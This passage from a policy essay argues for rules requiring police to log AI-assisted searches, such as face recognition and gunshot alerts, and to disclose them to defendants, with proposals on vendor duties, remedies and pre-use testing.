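| Gunshot alert that leads to a stop | No | Rarely | Yes | Usually, for the stop | Yes |
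| AI-drafted report | Rarely | Only if the draft has a telling error | Probably | Doubtful | Yes, if "use" includes writing records |
| Patrol forecast | No | Almost never | Doubtful | For the patrol only | Doubtful |

Materiality is a poor test for disclosure because a prosecutor must guess how a result would affect a verdict. It works especially badly for gunshot alerts, because a false alert can make a stop illegal without casting doubt on whether the man who was stopped had a pistol.

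A discovery rule based on relevance would close much more of the gap, but someone must first recognise that the output is relevant. New York has one of the broadest discovery statutes in the country, yet a judge there considered the reliability of the search in Muhammad Shah's case immaterial.

The "principal basis" test leaves open which decision counts. A legislature could settle that by listing the decisions: a stop, a place in a lineup, an arrest, a search or a charge. The search that put Hale in the lineup would then qualify. But a rule that applies only after one of these decisions would still come too late. When an analyst runs a search, nobody knows whether the result will matter, so she wouldn't know from the rule what to save.

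A rule has to take effect when police use the technology, because any later trigger would come too late to create a record, though not every duty has to start then. A sensible rule would make police log each use as it happens and make the prosecution tell the defence about it after an arrest or charge. It would give source code only to defendants who can show why they need it.

### Difficult cases for a use-based trigger

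A rule that applied only when police operate a tool would miss Jason Killinger's case, in which a casino ran the search. The Policing Project's *Our Framework*, model legislation from a centre at New York University's law school, counts an agency as a user if it accesses a system "or data derived therefrom", whoever owns it. A bill introduced in the New York State Legislature (2025) uses nearly the same wording.

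The officer would still have to know that software was involved. A security guard might say only that the casino recognised the man, so the rule should require police to ask how and write down the answer.

A rule would have to name AI-drafted reports separately, because writing up an arrest is arguably not part of the investigation. The New York bill does this, as does *Police AI Policies*, a set of model provisions for police departments.

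Patrol forecasts are the hardest for a rule to cover. Suppose software predicts crime on a block on Monday, and on Thursday an officer posted there sees a man drop a bag of drugs. Nobody was investigating him when the software ran. The New York bill lists "person-based predictive policing" among the covered tools but does not mention forecasts about places, although its list is not exhaustive.

Telling the man about the forecast would do little for his defence, since the officer saw the bag. The forecast would matter if the officer had stopped him partly because the software rated the block as dangerous, and the rule should then require disclosure. For ordinary patrols, a public record is more useful. The Policing Project wants agencies to publish a list or map of where they use such systems. For a patrol forecast, that means the places where enforcement has changed because of it.

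### Which tools to include

Critics objected to the federal committee's draft of Rule 707 because they thought "machine-generated evidence" covered too much. A use-based rule would face the same problem on a larger scale, because police use software for nearly everything.

The New York bill covers any AI "used to aid a law enforcement investigation", including by generating a lead. It excludes administrative tools that do not materially affect investigations, such as document management and spelling checks. That exclusion needs care because a company could describe a program that ranks 40,000 messages from a seized phone as document management, and the police would be the first to decide whether it had materially affected the case.

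A better test might be whether the defence can repeat the work. A keyword search returns every message that contains a certain word, so a lawyer who searches the same phone for the same word gets the same messages. Nobody can reconstruct a ranking without the program and its settings. The rule could cover software that identifies or ranks possible suspects, witnesses, places or items of evidence, and exempt searches that anyone can repeat, along with everyday lookups such as a shop's opening hours.

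Any list of tools will go out of date, which is a good reason to define tools by what they do but not a reason to go without a rule. Kiowa County Press' *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind* quotes Andrew Ferguson's prediction that police will put all the data in a case into an AI model, ask who the most likely suspect is, and then work backwards to check the answer. A statute that covers only face recognition would miss this, but a definition based on what the software does would cover it as soon as police started doing it.

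A broad definition is also easier to defend in a logging rule than it was in the draft of Rule 707. An agency that wrongly treats a tool as covered would lose only a few minutes logging it, whereas a party with a covered tool under the Rule 707 draft might have needed an expert witness.

Limiting the rule to serious crimes would save work, but police could get around the limit. Rouse points out that Maine allows face searches for offences that carry a possible sentence of at least a year. A detective who wants to search for a shoplifter can write up the theft as commercial burglary.

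### What police would have to record

The Policing Project would require a record of who used the system, when and for what purpose, what went in, what came out and what happened next. It wants this to support public reporting and checks on whether the tool works, and it notes that software can record many of the details automatically. For a search like Hale's, a useful log would contain:

- the original still and every edited version;
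- the program, its version and its settings, including any score threshold;
- the database and the number of photographs in it;
- the complete candidate list, with ranks and scores;
- the name of the person who chose from the list, and the reason for the choice;
- other searches for the same person, including those that found nobody.

The log needs to record the size of the database because larger databases contain more lookalikes. In Rouse's example, if one person in a million resembles the person on camera, a database of 12 million would contain about twelve lookalikes.

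Failed searches can also cast doubt on a match. Suppose the analyst had first tried a different still of the robber, and Hale's mug shot had not appeared among the top twenty. His lawyer could use that to question the later match, provided the log showed that his photograph was already in the database. In Francisco Arteaga's case, a state investigator found no match before New York police found one.

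AI-drafted reports need a different record. The ACLU (2024) says customers told a trade publication that Axon's Draft One did worse with long interviews, chases and noisy scenes. A label saying that an officer used AI would not help a lawyer find the resulting errors. The New York bill would also make agencies keep the first draft for as long as the final report, and log each change and all the material used. A companion bill in the state Senate has the same provisions.

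Privacy advocates have good reason to object to keeping all this, because Hale's candidate list contains the faces of nineteen people whom police may have no reason to suspect. *Police AI Policies* tells agencies to keep personal data for the shortest practicable period, which could mean deleting the list before Hale's lawyer asks for it. The Policing Project suggests sealing old data instead of destroying it, so that officers can reach it only through a set procedure such as a warrant. That seems the best compromise, provided the defence can use the procedure too.

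Deleting face recognition data can be a mistake even when police obtained it illegally. *The Face of Criminality* (Jones, 2026) reports that Maine requires police to delete unlawfully obtained face recognition data when they discover it. This protects the people in the photographs but could destroy a defendant's best proof of what police did.

### Telling the judge

Jones proposes that police get a warrant before they run a face search. The judge would record every application and could approve only systems that meet a minimum standard of accuracy across races. Jones reasons that a judge has no stake in the case, while a fellow officer who reviews a match may share the investigator's interest in it.

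This would have the advantage of creating a record outside police control, but it would be a weak check on Hale's search. The detective had no suspect yet, so a judge could ask little beyond whether the footage showed a crime and whether the face was clear enough to search with. The match's value as evidence mattered only later, when the detective asked for an arrest warrant.

A duty to describe the search in the affidavit would address that question directly and add only two or three sentences. When the trial judge in *State v. Tolbert* suppressed the evidence, he reasoned that a judge who had known about the software would have seen a red flag. The duty should also cover the reports that judges read after an arrest without a warrant. It should include results that point away from the suspect, such as those of the licence plate search that police allegedly left out in Robert Dillon's case.

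### Telling the defence before a plea

The legal scholar Daniel S. McConkie argues for pre-plea discovery that judges can enforce. Without it, innocent people may plead guilty, and guilty people may accept a longer sentence than they would have with more information.

For software, the duty to disclose has to start with the police. *Police AI Policies* would have them give the prosecutor a report that names the system and describes its role in the case, since neither the prosecutor nor the defense lawyer is likely to notice a tool that only generated a lead. Policing Project's *Police Disclosure of AI* adds that if courts never review an unreliable tool, officers may keep using it while the real offender stays free, a reason for disclosure that should appeal to police as well.

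The proposals differ on timing:

- Jones would tell people about a face search immediately on arrest.
- The New York bill would send the police report to the accused on arrest or citation, and allow up to 20 days to disclose any later use.
- The Policing Project's framework would have prosecutors disclose as soon as practicable after arraignment.

The last of these is too late for someone who pleads guilty at the arraignment. Even the 20-day limit is tight for Hale, whose plea offer came on about the 21st day. It would be safer to link the deadline to the offer, as New York's discovery statute does. A deadline linked to trial is worse than any of them. Willie Lynch's lawyer learned of the face search eight days before trial, according to the ABA Journal. Craig Johnson's lawyers learned of the one in his case only days before trial.

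The notice also needs to be easy to find, such as on a separate page headed "software used in this investigation." Criminal Legal News' *Buried in Plain Sight* describes prosecutors handing over huge digital files with no index and no time to read them before the plea deadline. Dashawn Garrett pleaded guilty while the facts he needed were in the margins of a 775-page disclosure.

Prosecutors can reasonably object to the cost and delay. A rough estimate for New York City suggests that preparing the notices would take little staff time. In 2018, about 14% of requests for face searches led to an arrest. If the same share of the roughly 26,000 searches in 2025 led to arrests, police would have had to prepare about 3,700 notices. At half an hour each, that is about 1,850 hours, or one full-time employee's work for a year. The arguments that follow a notice would take far more time.

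But lawyers already argue about these searches. Rouse cites advice that defence lawyers file a discovery motion whenever identity is at issue and police have an image of the suspect. Security cameras make such cases common. Requiring a yes or no answer on whether a search was run would make most of those motions unnecessary. The Law Commission of Ontario's *AI in Criminal Justice Project* (2025) warns that without consistent rules, courts may have to decide these questions case by case, with more delay and expense. The rule can therefore meet the cost objection by requiring a short automatic notice and making the candidate list and log available on request.

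Police may also object that disclosure would reveal their methods. They rarely need to hide that they used face recognition, since many departments discuss it in public. A judge can, however, keep the exact positions of gunshot sensors from the defendant. If the State insists that even the existence of a tool must stay secret, a judge could review the material privately and decide whether the defence needs it, much as courts already do with informants. If the defence does need it and the State will not disclose it, the prosecution may have to drop the case. The need for secrecy can limit what the State must reveal, but it doesn't justify letting the police alone decide.

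### Technical detail and trade secrets

A candidate list shows who else resembled the robber, but not how often the program makes mistakes with images like his. In its brief in Arteaga's case, EFF (2022) argued that each face recognition system has its own risk of error, which only robust discovery can reveal, and that human review cannot fix those errors.

A rule need not always require disclosure of source code. Moore and colleagues consider publishing the code neither necessary nor sufficient in general. They want a description that judges and defendants can understand and a system that outsiders can test.

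Companies reply that such access would expose their trade secrets and discourage innovation. The argument has worked even in small cases. Lesley describes a 2019 New York prosecution over a stolen pair of socks in which prosecutors used it to withhold information about a face search. A legislature could reject the argument by law, as Idaho has for pretrial risk assessment tools, which estimate whether someone will reoffend or miss court. Idaho gives defendants access to the records behind these tools and bars companies from blocking requests by claiming trade secrets.

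*The Missing Algorithm*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, seeks a balance between due process and intellectual property. One way to strike it is New Jersey's approach after *Pickett* and *Miles*, which requires the defence to show a particularised need before obtaining source code. In *Virginia v. Watson* (2020), a court ordered the maker of a DNA program to give defence experts its source code under a protective order. Trade secrecy is a fair reason to restrict disclosure of source code, but not of a candidate list, which contains no trade secret.

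The sample clause on technical detail in the Policing Project's *AI Governance Framework* (2025) would require vendors to produce source code and training data if the material bears on whether a court should "admit evidence" under *Daubert* or *Frye*. The clause would not help Hale, because his prosecutor never planned to offer the candidate list as evidence, even though the notes beside the clause explain that leads are often not evidence. The framework's general principle covers any information that would meaningfully assist the defence, and a legislature should use that broader wording. The framework is a "beta" version that the centre expects to revise substantially, so the clause may change.

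Some evidence suggests that access makes a difference. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists disputes over policing and criminal justice technology, with the challengers' level of access and the outcome of each. Of the first fifteen, all six with full access are marked as having achieved an outcome, while none of the four without access are. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because a settlement or an audit can produce both the access and the outcome. Many of these disputes were civil suits or public campaigns, where challengers have more time than Hale did.

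### Duties on vendors and other suppliers

A defence lawyer can't ask for a record without knowing that a company keeps it. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) describes a similar problem in *Cahoo*, a civil suit over Michigan's automated system for detecting unemployment fraud. Contractors argued that the system's decision trees and business rules were trade secrets. The court gave whoever controlled the data systems the main duty to propose search terms and name the people who held relevant records. It reasoned that a party should not use its better knowledge of its own data to obstruct discovery.

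Criminal courts could apply the same idea by making vendors list the logs, test results and known faults they hold. It would be simplest to put this duty in the purchase contract, where Moore and colleagues would also put transparency requirements. A company that rejects the terms can decline to sell to the police.

Private businesses and federal agencies are harder to bind. A state can't make the Department of Homeland Security follow its discovery law, and imposing record-keeping rules on every shop with a camera would be excessive. But the state could require its own police to ask for the probe image and the full results before acting on a match, except in emergencies. If the supplier refused, police would have to note the refusal in the file.

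Federal AI policy does not seem to block such a rule. The Policing Project's *Unpacking the New Federal AI Policy* concludes that states remain free to require disclosure and set purchasing standards for police AI.

### What happens when police or prosecutors do not comply

The New York bill has a good trigger but a weak remedy. The attorney general could sue an agency for breaking any part of it. Residents could sue only to make police publish their list of tools and adopt a policy, not over a failure to disclose a search in a particular case. Anyone suing would also have to give the agency 90 days' notice, so Hale would have been in prison for more than two months before he could sue.

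The Policing Project relies mainly on a regulator, which could fine an agency or suspend its use of a tool. Those penalties might change a department's habits, but they would not reopen a conviction. Jones would bar evidence that police obtained by breaking the warrant rule, and would let either the state or the injured person go to court. Jones thinks the threat of exclusion works because police have little reason to break a rule if they cannot use what they find.

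Excluding the candidate list from a concealed search would accomplish nothing, because the list was never introduced as evidence. The court would have to exclude the identification that came from it, and a guilty robber might then go free because a detective forgot a form. That is a serious objection to automatic exclusion, but a much weaker one to remedies that vary with the harm. If police still have the log, the judge can order them to disclose it and give the defense more time. If they destroyed it or never made it, the judge could exclude the lineup. A defendant who pleaded guilty without the notice could ask to withdraw the plea, but would have to show that the notice might have changed the decision to plead guilty.

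Postponing a trial can keep a defendant in jail longer. The Public Justice Center, which filed a brief in Craig Johnson's appeal, stressed the harm of unnecessary pretrial detention. A judge who postpones a trial because the State disclosed late should therefore consider releasing the defendant in the meantime.

None of these remedies works if nobody discovers the omission. *Police AI Policies* calls for a yearly audit of system logs, but the logs alone don't show what prosecutors told the defence. Each log entry needs a case number so that an auditor can sample searches and check the court files for the notice.

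### Testing before use

Disclosure helps criminal defendants. The Policing Project would extend it to people who are arrested but never prosecuted, because their cases may reveal wrongful arrests that no trial would expose. Someone whom police stop after a false gunshot alert and release ten minutes later would still receive no disclosure. The best protection for that person is to decide whether the tool works well enough before police start using it.

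Several proposals would require tools to be approved or tested before police use them. Under the Policing Project's framework, an agency would need authorisation for each tool, and would first have to show that the tool suits its purpose and performs as expected. Rouse suggests that a statute could require approval from a national commission on forensic science. In *Input Regarding AI and Criminal Justice* (2024), the Wilson Center for Science and Justice at Duke University recommends that police not use AI unless test results show that it delivers its expected benefits and that police can control the risks. The centre also wants a strong presumption in favour of AI whose reasoning people can follow, but only for systems aimed at "providing evidence against criminal defendants", which might leave out a tool that only supplies leads.

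Rouse defends requiring tests of a program even though police can act on an anonymous call or a hunch without validating anything, and the program probably does better than a hunch. The argument draws on *Illinois v. Lidster* (2004), in which the Supreme Court expected limited police resources and public annoyance to keep traffic checkpoints from spreading. Following a hunch takes an officer's time, which limits how many people it affects. Software removes most of that limit, and one flaw can recur in thousands of searches. Police also cannot test tips in advance, because every caller is different, but they can test a program because it works the same way in each case until someone changes it.

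Comparing leads to tips supports a narrower rule. It would be unreasonable to require a *Daubert* hearing before an officer may follow a lead, and a tool that a detective tries once in an emergency hardly justifies a national commission. But leads can affect later evidence, as when a lineup is built around a lookalike, so the comparison does not defeat a duty to disclose. Courts also consider the source of tips. For example, a judge considers an informant's reliability before issuing a warrant on the informant's word.

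Cost is a stronger objection to testing than to disclosure, because a department with ten officers cannot run a scientific trial. Small departments shouldn't have to run their own. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* proposes that the Justice Department's research institute evaluate AI-drafted reports and share the results with state and local agencies, as a model for other tools. The Policing Project would also let regulators waive parts of the assessment for a tool much like one they had already approved.

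Approval can go out of date as quickly as a list of tools. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* recommends a formal reassessment at least once a year. California audits its pretrial risk assessment tools every three years, according to Moore and colleagues, who want similar audits throughout the justice system. Three years is a long time between audits for software that a vendor may update every few weeks. A major update should prompt a new test, even if the next scheduled review isn't due.

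Approval could not have replaced disclosure in Hale's case, because even a recent test of face recognition software shows little about its accuracy on one hooded face seen from above. Approval matters more for gunshot alerts, because a defence lawyer with every document about one alert could not work out how often the system mistakes other noises for gunfire. Researchers could measure this by firing blanks and setting off fireworks near the microphones before the city signed a contract.
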